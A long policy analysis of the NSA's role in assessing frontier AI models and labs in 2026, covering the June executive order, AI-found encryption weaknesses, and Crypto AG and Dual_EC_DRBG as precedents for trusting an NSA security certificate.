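George defended the NSA's work on DES at RSA's 2011 conference, telling the audience, "We're actually pretty good guys." As far as anyone has shown, he was right about the S-boxes. When he spoke, Dual_EC_DRBG was still on NIST's approved list and the default in RSA's BSAFE library.

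## What the NSA does for frontier AI labs in 2026

In 2026 the NSA decides which AI models are good enough at hacking for the government to examine before release, and it advises AI companies about foreign spies. No public document shows it certifying that a company is secure. News reports tend to describe all of this work as testing or securing AI, without separating the assessment of a model's hacking ability from advice about threats to the company.

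| Activity | Question it answers | What the NSA publicly does |
|---|---|---|
| testing a model's abilities | What could someone do with this model? | helps run classified tests of hacking ability, and decides which models count as highly capable |
| advising on threats | Who wants the lab's technology, and how might they get it? | publishes warnings, and says it works with labs against foreign spies |
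| attacking a lab's defences as a test | Could a skilled intruder steal the weights? | has orders to form partnerships that may include "joint AI red-team exercises", but has announced none |
| certifying security | Does the lab meet a stated standard that others can rely on? | nothing |

A good result on one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. A lab can have excellent defences and still train a model that hacks into banks, or it can keep a harmless model on a badly defended server.

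### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack, and to work out how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on will qualify. If the model will, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

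The order does not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that only part of the scheme is voluntary and complained that the NSA applies the label using "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). A company can't refuse the label, even if it refuses to hand over its model. It may not see the assessment either, because the order requires officials to share assessments only "as appropriate". Under the order, the label does little beyond showing which models the government would like to see, so Koopman's complaint will matter more if other officials start using the label for other purposes.

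The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement for a different reason: the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert is in a position to catch mistakes.

The administration finished the detailed framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Public information about it comes mainly from people who attended or heard about White House meetings and spoke anonymously to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. A covered model must have "state-of-the-art" abilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the thresholds and the list of trusted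 partners are also secret.

The framework requires models to stay in high-security environments during the 30 days, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who does. These rules protect a model while officials examine it. As described so far, they don't involve inspecting the developer's own networks, buildings or staff, so a lab could complete the process without the NSA learning whether a foreign spy could steal its weights.

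### How the NSA and CAISI divide the work

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body within NIST, was already testing models before the order. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and the labs also supplied versions with weaker safeguards so that testers could see what the models could do. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) dates the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to May and says the testing would take place in classified environments.

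The June order gave NIST only a consulting role. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from an organisation that places technical experts in government, notes that this surprised some people, given CAISI's experience. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations, though the NSA's AI Security Center reportedly works with CAISI on them. The NSA now decides and NIST advises, which reverses the arrangement in the 1987 law on cryptographic standards.

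Outsiders may also be losing access to CAISI's results. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). The letter does not establish that the reports were true. If they were, the public would have neither the NSA's classified results nor CAISI's civilian ones.

### Advice, red-teaming and the missing certificate

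In a separate document from the same month, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the White House offered to help defend the labs themselves. The memorandum gave the NSA, acting through its AI Security Center, the Director of National Intelligence and the Departments of War and Energy 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, research that companies can't do alone, and better physical and computer security for data centres. Companies could also get technical support similar to what the NSA gives defence contractors.

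The list also includes "joint AI red-team exercises", a term the memorandum does not define. These could be attacks on a lab's defences, but AI developers often use "red-teaming" to mean trying to make a model misbehave. The NSA could therefore carry out the instruction by testing models, without trying to break into a lab's network.

RAND's case for government help concerns the network. Its 2024 report on model weights grades attackers from OC1 to OC5 and describes five matching levels of defence. RAND thought a company would need help from the national security community to reach the highest level, which is meant to stop the most capable states. Most of the help in NSPM-11 fits this reasoning. For example, a company cannot collect foreign intelligence on its attackers or search classified records before hiring an engineer. But a lab's need for this help does not give outsiders a reason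 to accept the government's word that the lab is secure.

Members of Congress have also sought an NSA security playbook for AI companies on protecting advanced models from theft. Public documents do not make clear whether the agency has finished one. The clearest published example of its advice to the labs is still the joint advisory on Chinese distillation.

Two other schemes come closer to certification. NSPM-11 told the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing AI systems, including "conformity verification" of high-security ones. Someone could later base a certificate on these methods, but they are for AI that national security agencies use, and the memorandum does not ask the NSA to issue statements about companies. In September, six companies signed a White House agreement that relies on independent audits and internal controls, as Duball reports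 in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The deadline for hiring the auditors is 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The labs choose and pay the auditors, and the NSA has no announced role in their work.

### The NSA as a customer

The NSA also wants to use the models. At an event in Maryland in August, its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's article *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or receiving a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say which companies the NSA was talking to, or whether any had given it an unreleased model.

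Unnamed current and former officials told the *New York Times* that the NSA was already experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos, a model known for finding and exploiting software flaws. They said the agency was using it to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it found weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The NSA therefore wants good hacking models for both of its missions, and its director also decides which models are good enough at hacking to deserve government scrutiny.

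The Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax some limits on military use, and Anthropic sued. The NSA obtained exceptions and kept using Anthropic's models, although parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during a dispute over export controls. A lab that lets NSA staff examine its security is therefore opening itself to a customer whose parent department may be in court against it.

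The executive order could give the NSA another way to learn useful secrets. It directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, where AI companies and others would co-ordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The order does not specify whether the NSA may exploit a flaw it learns about there before the fix reaches users.

### The encryption warning of December 2026

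The conflict between the NSA's missions became much more concrete once AI models started finding weaknesses in encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (interstice, 2026), a LessWrong repost of an Axios column from 6 December, covers the months before the public warning. According to the column, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer that their models were progressing unexpectedly fast on the relevant mathematics. The labs had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The column names no sources for this.

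On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Outside cryptographers judged that the attack did not threaten anything in use. Many people then confused this research with discoveries the companies had disclosed only to the government.

On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced in a joint statement that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate warning the same day, described in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA urged the owners of classified and military networks to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption, and told them to find and remove several methods that the government had not approved. Some of these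 methods are common in websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies. The NSA did not say in the guidance that anyone had broken them.

Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, endorsed the call that day, and the price of bitcoin fell sharply over the following days. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the two companies had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when". The evidence that the disclosures happened therefore comes from official statements and the companies' own account, not from leaks.

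None of these statements named the weakened algorithms. NIST's short statement on 3 December didn't either, though it promised to retire older encryption sooner. Soghoian (2026) observes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the most useful source of technical information was therefore the NSA, which many cryptographers regard as a malicious actor. Experts tried to work out the details from the NSA's list of methods to remove. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was "broken", a word that cryptographers also use for attacks too slow to carry out. P-256 is the curve that keeps outsiders from computing the trapdoor value in Dual_EC_DRBG.

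Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, called the matter serious and advised people to assume that elliptic curves and RSA, another common kind of encryption, were both affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. These views are compatible, since a weakness can be serious over several years without being an immediate danger.

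### Reports of pauses and of models held back

Other reports, nearly all based on anonymous sources, described what the NSA had asked of the labs in return. On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused cryptography research at the NSA's request. Reuters followed three days later with a story that The Jerusalem Post ran as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google had also paused, and had brought its cryptography research almost to a standstill in November. One of them said that Anthropic had been holding off since October. The Axios column also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether every lab complied.

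The same two people described rules that the NSA was considering:

- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding from AI-assisted codebreaking.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. OpenAI and Anthropic have already adopted one of the ideas in some form. They said on 5 December that they were restricting customers' attempts to find weaknesses in widely used cryptography. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to the others, and said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

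A right to see findings first would let the NSA choose between getting a weakness fixed and exploiting it, as it can with a secret flaw in Windows. The reports do not mention any limit on how long the agency could withhold a finding.

Axios also reported that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the labs' codebreaking research. If that fear prompted the requests, the government had in effect judged the labs' security too weak for this work, but it has published no assessment that would let anyone check that judgment.

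The column claims that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", which it likens to a secret regulatory regime. A note at the top of the reposted version attributes these rejections to the NSA, but the column itself does not. The column names no model, company or source. Part of the claim may refer to June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. The rest is hard to reconcile with an order that creates no licensing requirement, although a company that depends on the government's goodwill may agree to delay a release without being legally required to.

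The NSA replied on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (*NSA backs AI firms in cryptography research row*, The Straits Times, 2026). It said it was helping the labs defend themselves against foreign spies so that American companies could develop the technology "at full speed with confidence". But DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked the labs to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The agency could consider its statement true even if it had, because a pause in one sensitive field need not slow AI development as a whole. The reports of a pause are fairly strong, since several news organisations obtained them and Altman did not deny them when he had the chance. The evidence for the proposed rules and the rejected models is much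 weaker.

### Did the NSA already know?

Soghoian, a specialist in privacy and security, asks whether the NSA found the encryption weaknesses before the AI labs did. The agency says it employs more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, and even the documents Snowden leaked revealed very little about their codebreaking achievements. If the NSA knew and stayed silent, companies lost years they could have used to replace their encryption calmly. They now face a rushed migration that could itself take important systems out of service. Soghoian presents this as a possibility and offers no evidence that it happened, and only people with access to classified information can settle the question.

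The agency's December warning to the owners of military networks is weak evidence of whether it already knew about the weakness. An agency that had just learned of a serious weakness would warn them, but so would one that had known for years and had counted on nobody else finding it, since the labs' disclosures would have shown that its advantage was ending.

The US government has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a security flaw it discovers. Soghoian thinks it is biased towards secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. If it doesn't, the NSA could have kept such a discovery secret without justifying the decision to anyone outside the intelligence agencies.

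## How far the precedents apply to assessing an AI lab

The NSA has not publicly certified any AI lab, so anyone deciding how far to trust such a certificate has to start from the agency's record in other work, mostly on ciphers and random number generators. Inspecting a company is a different job, and some of the differences are reasons to trust the agency more.

### The cases side by side

| | Crypto AG | Dual_EC_DRBG | Juniper's firewalls | The short DES key |
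|---|---|---|---|---|
| How an agency vouched | the CIA and BND secretly owned the seller | the NSA wrote the standard and reportedly paid RSA to make it a default | the NSA's parent department reportedly required the generator | the NSA advised on the standard |
| Who relied on it | over 120 governments | US agencies, software companies and their customers | banks, telecommunications companies and US agencies | US agencies and banks worldwide |
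| What the agency gained | foreign governments' messages | probably the ability to predict the output | unknown, because Juniper used its own Q | probably an early ability to search all the keys |
| Who could have checked | customers and engineers, who found some of the weaknesses | anyone could see that a trapdoor was possible, but not whether someone held d | Juniper and the testing laboratory, which both missed the fault | anyone who could count the keys |
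| How long it lasted | from the 1950s to 2018 | from 2004 to 2013 as RSA's default | from 2008 to at least the end of 2015 | from 1977 to the late 1990s |
| Who else came to use it | allied services and probably Cuba | nobody, as far as the public record goes | an intruder, from 2012 | a civil liberties group, in 1998 |

Other people eventually used three of these four weaknesses. The exception is Dual_EC_DRBG with the standard's own points, where access depended on one secret number that its holder could keep secure.

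DES is the closest match to a lab assessment because the NSA was evaluating someone else's design. The agency behaved well on one part of the cipher and badly on another. But no agency in these cases inspected a company's defences, found a way in and kept quiet about it. Because the events differ, anyone who uses these cases as precedents for AI labs has to show that the incentives are similar.

### The argument from precedent

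The case for distrusting an NSA certificate on historical grounds goes roughly like this:

1. To assess a lab properly, the agency has to learn how to break into it.
2. The agency would sometimes gain more from keeping a way in than from having the lab close it.
3. It could leave that way in out of its report, and outsiders could not tell.
4. When intelligence agencies had similar knowledge, motives and cover in the past, they vouched for security that they could defeat.

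If all this is right, outsiders should trust the agency less than they would trust an equally skilled assessor that did not want access to the lab's systems, but that does not mean they should ignore the agency's certificate.

### What an inspection would teach the agency

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), recommends that NSA and CISA red teams test the labs' security. To show how thorough such teams can be, it cites a CISA red team that spent eight months imitating a skilled state attacker against one civilian federal agency. The team got into the network, compromised it and looked for routes into other systems. Private testers typically take two or three months.

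A similar exercise at a lab would aim to give the testers a proven method of reaching the model weights, so the agency would almost certainly learn how to break in. But this knowledge would go out of date as the lab fixed the reported holes, rebuilt servers and changed suppliers, whereas a foreign ministry might keep the same Crypto AG machines for years. Other knowledge would last longer, such as the layout of a data centre or the names of the few employees who can copy the weights. Mitch and colleagues also suggest that the Pentagon's vetting agency could run background checks on lab staff and keep monitoring their criminal and financial records. Those checks would help catch spies, but the government would also learn which people with access to the weights were in debt.

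### Whether the agency would want a way in

The NSA has said openly that it wants access to all the models. In the Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), the agency describes both of its interests, protecting the companies "while simultaneously advancing research that improves national security". Tom's Hardware, a technology site, relays a report that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos for offensive hacking and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency.

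If accurate, that report weakens the argument from precedent as much as it supports it. An agency that gets the model, and engineers to help run it, has little reason to steal it. It also has little reason to steal users' data, because the government can demand the data from an American company with a legal order. The CIA and the BND had no such legal route to Egypt's diplomatic messages. If a lab caught the NSA in its network, the agency could also lose the co-operation of the whole industry.

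Hidden access would be most useful when the company and the government were in a dispute, as happened once when parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5. It would also be useful if a lab made a codebreaking discovery and was slow to report it. So the agency might well want lasting access to a lab, but the motive is weaker and less constant than in the Crypto AG case.

### Whether anyone would notice an omission

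Hiding a weakness in a product leaves evidence. Crypto AG's customers had the machines in their offices, and NIST published the suspicious point Q. An assessor who leaves a weakness out of a report creates no such evidence. If someone finds it later, the assessor can say that the team missed it, and such claims are often true because even good testers miss things.

Soghoian recalls a dispute that shows how hard such questions are to settle. In April 2014 researchers revealed Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. Bloomberg reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA had known about the bug for at least two years and had used it. The NSA denied this. Examining the bug could not show who was right, because it would have looked the same whether or not the NSA had known about it.

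A lab is better placed than an OpenSSL user was. It can record what the testers do on its network, though not what they notice and choose not to try. It can then ask about a server they examined closely but did not mention. Outside customers would not see the logs and probably would not see the full report.

The inspectors might be honest, like the Crypto AG engineers whose managers overruled them. An NSA red team could record everything it found, and someone senior could still remove a finding before the report reached the lab.

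### How much the old cases can prove

Nobody can work out how often the NSA's assurances have been false. Successful deceptions are the least likely to become known, and the Crypto AG deception took decades to come out. The agency must also have given a great deal of sound advice that never made the news. The few known cases show only that an intelligence agency will sometimes give false assurances, and perhaps under what conditions.

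People also still disagree about Dual_EC_DRBG. In *Dual_EC_DRBG with Justin Schuh and Matthew Green* (2024), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, the two guests debated whether the NSA had planted the backdoor on purpose or had blundered. The evidence favours a deliberate backdoor. If it was a blunder, it is weaker evidence about the agency's motives, but an agency that promotes a generator with a possible trapdoor, resists the obvious repair and does not notice the problem is still not a reliable assessor.

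### The agency's interest in keeping rivals out

The best reason to believe an NSA assessment is that the agency badly wants to keep China and Russia from stealing AI models. A stolen model could help them find flaws in American networks, and the NSA would have to deal with the results. The agency therefore has a strong reason to find and report a security flaw that a Chinese team could use. Its work on the DES S-boxes and the Windows certificate flaw supports this.

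This reason does not cover a weakness that the agency believes nobody else can exploit. But such weaknesses should be rarer in a lab than in a cipher, because an assessor does not design what it assesses. At Crypto AG, the NSA wrote the algorithms and could shape each flaw to suit its own skills. A red team is limited to the holes that the lab's engineers left by accident, and most of these, such as weak passwords, let in anyone, including Chinese intelligence.

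The NSA would be the only one able to use a security hole only if using it required something that nobody else had, such as a tap on a particular cable or a piece of unpublished mathematics. Suppose, for illustration, that the agency had known for years how to break 256-bit elliptic curves, and that a lab protected remote connections to its servers with keys on such a curve. NSA testers could report every bad password and unlocked door but not mention the curve. The lab would be safer from everyone else, but the NSA could still get in. In 2026, AI companies reported weaknesses that some outside experts think involve these curves. In this example, the NSA would have begun to lose its exclusive access even though nobody had leaked anything.

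An agency that assesses a lab's security can also end up helping to design it. The White House has told the NSA to offer labs technical support and help with computer security. If the NSA recommended the same access-control product to every lab, one undisclosed flaw in that product would expose them all, much as one point Q exposed every product that used it.

### Domestic companies and foreign customers

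Another objection is that the NSA spies on foreigners, and an American lab is not foreign. Crypto AG's buyers were foreign governments that the CIA wanted to read. Anthropic and OpenAI are more like the American banks that, according to Richard George, were the reason DES had to be as good as advertised.

RSA and Juniper were also American, which weakens the objection. The NSA could take an interest in what the companies' customers sent without regarding the companies as enemies. Similarly, Switzerland's foreign intelligence service exploited Crypto AG's machines while helping to protect Swiss institutions, so foreign customers bore most of the risk.

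AI labs have foreign customers too. A German ministry that sends documents to an American model worries that China might steal them and that the United States might read them. The NSA is well qualified to judge the risk from China. But the ministry would suspect the NSA itself of reading the documents, so an NSA certificate that they were safe from the United States would do very little to reassure it, even if the certificate were accurate.

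Some of this distrust is already visible. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, treats the US government's exclusive preview under the June executive order as part of a shift in which decisions about who may use frontier AI move from open politics into national security. UNN's *Європу непокоїть можливий контроль США над шифруванням через ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Politico story, reports that European experts fear becoming dependent on American intelligence for research on AI and codebreaking. In Collins (2026), *‘You want to control your own AI’*, the founder behind the Pegasus phone spyware, which is sold to governments, tells governments to control their own AI instead of relying on American AI.

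Foreign buyers still accept some American assurances. Kostyuk and Landau examine why NIST regained the trust of the world's cryptographers after Dual_EC_DRBG and still supplies cryptography internationally. They stress that NIST is neither a regulator nor a national security agency. This suggests that the precedents mainly damage trust in assessors that also intercept communications, and do less damage to trust in the American government as a whole.

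### A reserved weakness can change hands

Juniper's firewalls show that a secret way in meant only for the NSA could still harm Americans, because someone else could take it over. Checkoway and colleagues compare the affair with Clipper, an NSA encryption system of 1993 that openly gave the US government a way to recover users' keys. The generator in ScreenOS worked in effect like Clipper, except that nobody had announced it. The intruder then took it over by replacing Q.

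Something similar could happen at a lab. Suppose its servers accept software updates from a supplier, and the NSA knows it could compel that supplier to send a malicious one. The agency leaves this out of its report because no foreign state has the same legal power. But a foreign intruder could send a malicious update by breaking into the supplier, and the lab would not be watching for one because the NSA had not warned it.

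The consequences could be worse than at Juniper, because a patch shut out the holder of the intruder's Q there, but no patch can recover weights that a thief has copied. Checkoway and colleagues conclude that anyone who proposes a new system of reserved access should have to prove that nobody can subvert it as the intruder subverted ScreenOS. An agency that concealed a hole in a lab's security could not offer such proof without admitting that the hole existed.

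This also gives the agency a reason to be honest. An accidental hole in a company's network is much easier for others to discover than the number d, so an NSA official who remembers Juniper should expect the hole to stay secret for less time. The official may not act on that, because the benefit of keeping the hole secret comes at once, while the loss may come years later or fall on somebody else.

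### Who has made the comparison for AI

Edward Snowden raised the NSA's history when OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former NSA director, to its board and the board's safety and security committee in June 2024. OpenAI (2024) presented the appointment as a sign of its commitment to security and cited his expertise. Snowden responded, "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products," and said there could be only one reason for the choice (Roytburg, 2024). His conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. A company that wants to keep out foreign spies has an obvious use for a former NSA director, and OpenAI announced the appointment in a press release, whereas Crypto AG's owners concealed their ownership through a law firm in Liechtenstein.

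The encryption dispute of December 2026 revived interest in this history. Soghoian links the NSA's past efforts to put backdoors into standards with the secrecy about what AI companies had found. In *The New Crypto Wars*, Hinchcliffe (2026) borrows the name of the older fights over government control of encryption and warns against a permanent monopoly over discovery. Both focus mainly on who gets to learn about broken ciphers. The same suspicion applies to an agency assessing a lab, but the cases differ because a cipher protects the whole public, while a lab's network mostly protects the lab and its users.

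People who favour a role for the intelligence agencies tend to cite the agencies' skill. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, says the NSA is the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to red-team the top models. He calls its secret scrutiny of them "smart, proactive thinking" and does not mention its record on encryption standards. Mitch and colleagues say a lab might refuse a government red team because of concerns about intellectual property, users' privacy, disruption or further government scrutiny. They do not mention that the testers' employer might want to use the findings, although one of their peer reviewers, Ben Buchanan, wrote about this subject in *Nobody But Us*.

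*The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) takes a middle position for a reason unrelated to Crypto AG or Dual_EC_DRBG. It was published in May, in response to a proposal to put a centre for evaluating models under the Director of National Intelligence. Uren argues that the agencies should help with this work but not be in charge of it, because models also raise questions about biological and chemical weapons that the NSA is not equipped to answer. This is a good argument about testing models, but it has less force for the narrower job of finding out whether a spy could steal the weights, which is what the NSA knows best.

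### An example with invented numbers

A small calculation can illustrate how a conflict of interest affects a certificate. The inputs are made up, so only the pattern matters.

Suppose that of 1,000 labs, 600 are sound, 300 have an ordinary flaw that any capable attacker could use, and 100 have a flaw that only the agency could use. An honest and skilled assessor passes 95 percent of the sound labs and wrongly passes 10 percent of each flawed group. An equally skilled but conflicted assessor passes the same shares of the first two groups, but it passes 95 percent of the third because it wants those labs to keep their flaws.

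The honest assessor passes 570 sound labs, 30 with an ordinary flaw and 10 with an agency-only flaw, or 610 in all. The chance that a lab with a certificate has an agency-only flaw is therefore

10 / 610 = 1.6%.

The conflicted assessor passes 570, 30 and 95, or 695 in all, and the chance becomes

95 / 695 = 13.7%.

This is higher than the 10 percent before the inspection. The conflicted assessor has removed most of the labs with ordinary flaws, so labs with agency-only flaws make up a larger share of the rest.

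The chance that a lab has an ordinary flaw falls from 30 percent to 4.9 percent if an honest assessor passes it, and to 4.3 percent if a conflicted one does. Both assessors pass the same 30 labs with ordinary flaws, but the conflicted one passes more labs overall, so its percentage is lower even though it was no more careful.

In practice a customer does not know which kind of assessor it is dealing with. If q is the probability that the assessor is conflicted, the chance of an agency-only flaw after a pass is

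(10 + 85q) / (610 + 85q).

At q = 0.2 this is 4.3 percent, and it rises to the starting figure of 10 percent when q is two-thirds. With these inputs, a pass is still mildly reassuring about agency-only flaws unless the customer thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that the assessor is hiding them.

The honest expert may not exist, and the alternative to the NSA might be a private firm with no conflict of interest but less skill. CISA is the obvious civilian candidate, but Mitch and colleagues note that it lost red-team staff in the government cuts of early 2025. The next table adds two honest but weaker testers, which both miss 30 percent of ordinary flaws. One also misses 30 percent of the agency-only flaws, while the other misses 95 percent of them because it does not know such attacks are possible.

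| | Sound | Ordinary flaw | Agency-only flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any inspection | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After a pass from the honest expert | 93.4% | 4.9% | 1.6% |
| After a pass from the conflicted expert | 82.0% | 4.3% | 13.7% |
| After a pass from a weaker tester who misses 30% of both kinds | 82.6% | 13.0% | 4.3% |
| After a pass from a weaker tester who cannot see agency-only flaws | 75.5% | 11.9% | 12.6% |

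The weaker, independent tester, which misses 30 percent of everything, leaves about the same total risk as the conflicted expert, but of the opposite kind. An American company that fears Chinese thieves should therefore prefer the expert, while a foreign ministry that fears the NSA should prefer the independent tester. But if nobody outside the agency can recognise an agency-only flaw, the independent tester loses most of this advantage, because it unknowingly passes labs with such flaws and leaves the customer hardly better off than if it had passed them deliberately.

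These figures also assume that an agency-only flaw stays that way. Suppose instead that each year there is a 10 percent chance of someone else getting hold of it. Over three years that comes to 27 percent. The chance that a lab with a certificate has a flaw that outsiders can use by then is

4.3% + 0.27 × 13.7% = 8.0%

after a conflicted pass, and 5.4 percent after an honest one. The conflict of interest now matters even to a customer who does not mind the NSA.

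The results depend a good deal on the inputs. If only 2 percent of labs had an agency-only flaw and 68 percent were sound, a lab that the conflicted assessor passed would have a 2.7 percent chance of such a flaw, which many customers would accept. The assumption that most labs are sound may be too optimistic. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) mentions an early December Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI remained vulnerable to state hackers. If so, a competent assessor would fail many labs today, and customers could believe those failures whoever the assessor was. In the example, fewer than one in ten of the labs that the conflicted assessor fails is sound.

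A certificate from the NSA would therefore be good evidence that a lab could resist thieves other than the NSA, at least for a while. An investor worried about losing the weights to China could reasonably take it into account. The German ministry could use it for the same purpose, but would need other evidence to find out whether the Americans were reading its documents.

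## Safeguards against a compromised assessor

A customer who can't tell whether the NSA is hiding something can still ask for an assessment that would make hiding it harder. Cryptographers have worked on this problem since the Snowden leaks of 2013, and Britain once ran a comparable scheme for a Chinese equipment maker. Their methods would have stopped some, but not all, of the past compromises.

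### Constants that anyone can verify

The NSA could have prevented the suspicion about Dual_EC_DRBG by deriving the point Q from a published phrase. To do this, a designer hashes the phrase with a counter and uses the result as an x-coordinate. If no point on the curve has that x-coordinate, the designer increases the counter and tries again.

On the toy curve, suppose the first result is 4. For x = 4, x³ + 2x + 2 is 74, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 17. No whole number has a square that leaves 6, so the curve has no point with x = 4. If the second result is 13, the remainder is 15. 7² leaves the same remainder, so Q is (13, 7). Anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same point.

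A dishonest designer could try many phrases and publish the most convenient one, but this would hardly help with the trapdoor. A designer who stored 2^80 multiples of P and tried 2^80 phrases would hit a stored point with a probability of about

2^80 × 2^80 / 2^256 = 2^−96.

It would help much more with a more common flaw. If one curve in a million had a weakness known only to the designer, the designer could probably find one by trying a few million phrases. Critics have this worry about P-256, because its designers derived it from a starting number that nobody has explained. In 2014, NIST's reviewers asked for new curves from a public process. In its reply, NIST (2015) accepted that the questions about the curves' origin were legitimate, but said it knew of no attack on the curves.

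Constants with a verifiable origin are not always the safest. IBM chose the DES S-boxes using criteria it kept secret. Tables derived from a published phrase would have raised less suspicion, but they would probably have been weaker against differential cryptanalysis.

This safeguard would also have done little for Juniper's customers because, as Checkoway and colleagues found, the intruder replaced the constant Q in the code. If the firewall had recalculated Q from a phrase each time it started, the intruder would have had to change that routine too, and a reviewer might have noticed.

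An assessor has the most discretion in choosing which of an AI lab's servers, offices and employees to examine. Inspectors who wanted to preserve a weakness could spend their time elsewhere. To prevent this, the lab could number its systems, and a later public lottery could determine which ones the inspectors must test. If the lottery selected the system with the weakness, the inspectors could still leave the weakness out of their report.

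### Open competitions

In 1994 NIST approved the NSA's Clipper system as a standard, although only two of the 320 public comments supported it. NIST chose its next major cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), in an open competition where cryptographers attacked each other's entries at public conferences. Kostyuk and Landau report that NIST worried that the NSA might enter its own cipher or privately report a classified flaw in someone else's. The NSA did neither. A Belgian design won, and the NSA later approved AES for classified data in products it had certified.

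Dual_EC_DRBG would probably have lost such a contest. It was far slower than the alternatives, and rival designers would have had a reason to publicise the trapdoor. Certicom's employees, who had no competing entry, mentioned it mainly in a patent application.

But a competition can't reveal an attack that no participant knows. SIKE had reached the fourth round of NIST's later project on post-quantum encryption (methods meant to withstand quantum computers) when researchers broke it in 2022. Breaking its smallest version took about an hour on one ordinary processor core. If an intelligence agency had found that attack earlier and said nothing, the other participants would have gone on trusting SIKE.

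An AI lab can't publish a map of its network for strangers to attack, but it could publish the design of the system that holds its model weights. It could also build a replica containing worthless weights and pay outsiders to break in. These steps would reveal errors in the design, but not a badly configured server in the real data centre.

### What NIST changed after 2014

NIST's reviewers wanted it to be able to reject the NSA's advice. One of them, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest, said that all communications between the two agencies about standards should be in writing and on the public record. NIST went most of the way:

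- It accepts proposals for standards only in writing.
- It names the NSA as the designer when the NSA designs something, although the law may prevent it from naming individuals.
- It publishes comments on drafts, including the NSA's, unless there is a legal obstacle.
- It allows appeals, but only about whether it followed its own procedures.

NIST also promised to revise its memorandum with the NSA and put another $6 million into cryptographic and related work in 2015. NIST had four cryptographers when it approved Dual_EC_DRBG, and more than three times as many by 2019.

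Under these rules, outside researchers would have known from the start that the NSA had designed the generator. The agency's advice not to correct the bias would probably have been public too. The rules would not have affected the reported payment to RSA or the "customer requirement" at Juniper, because neither involved NIST. The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA, and informal conversations between them leave no record. One commenter on NIST's draft procedures warned that "informal channels are a way to breach transparency".

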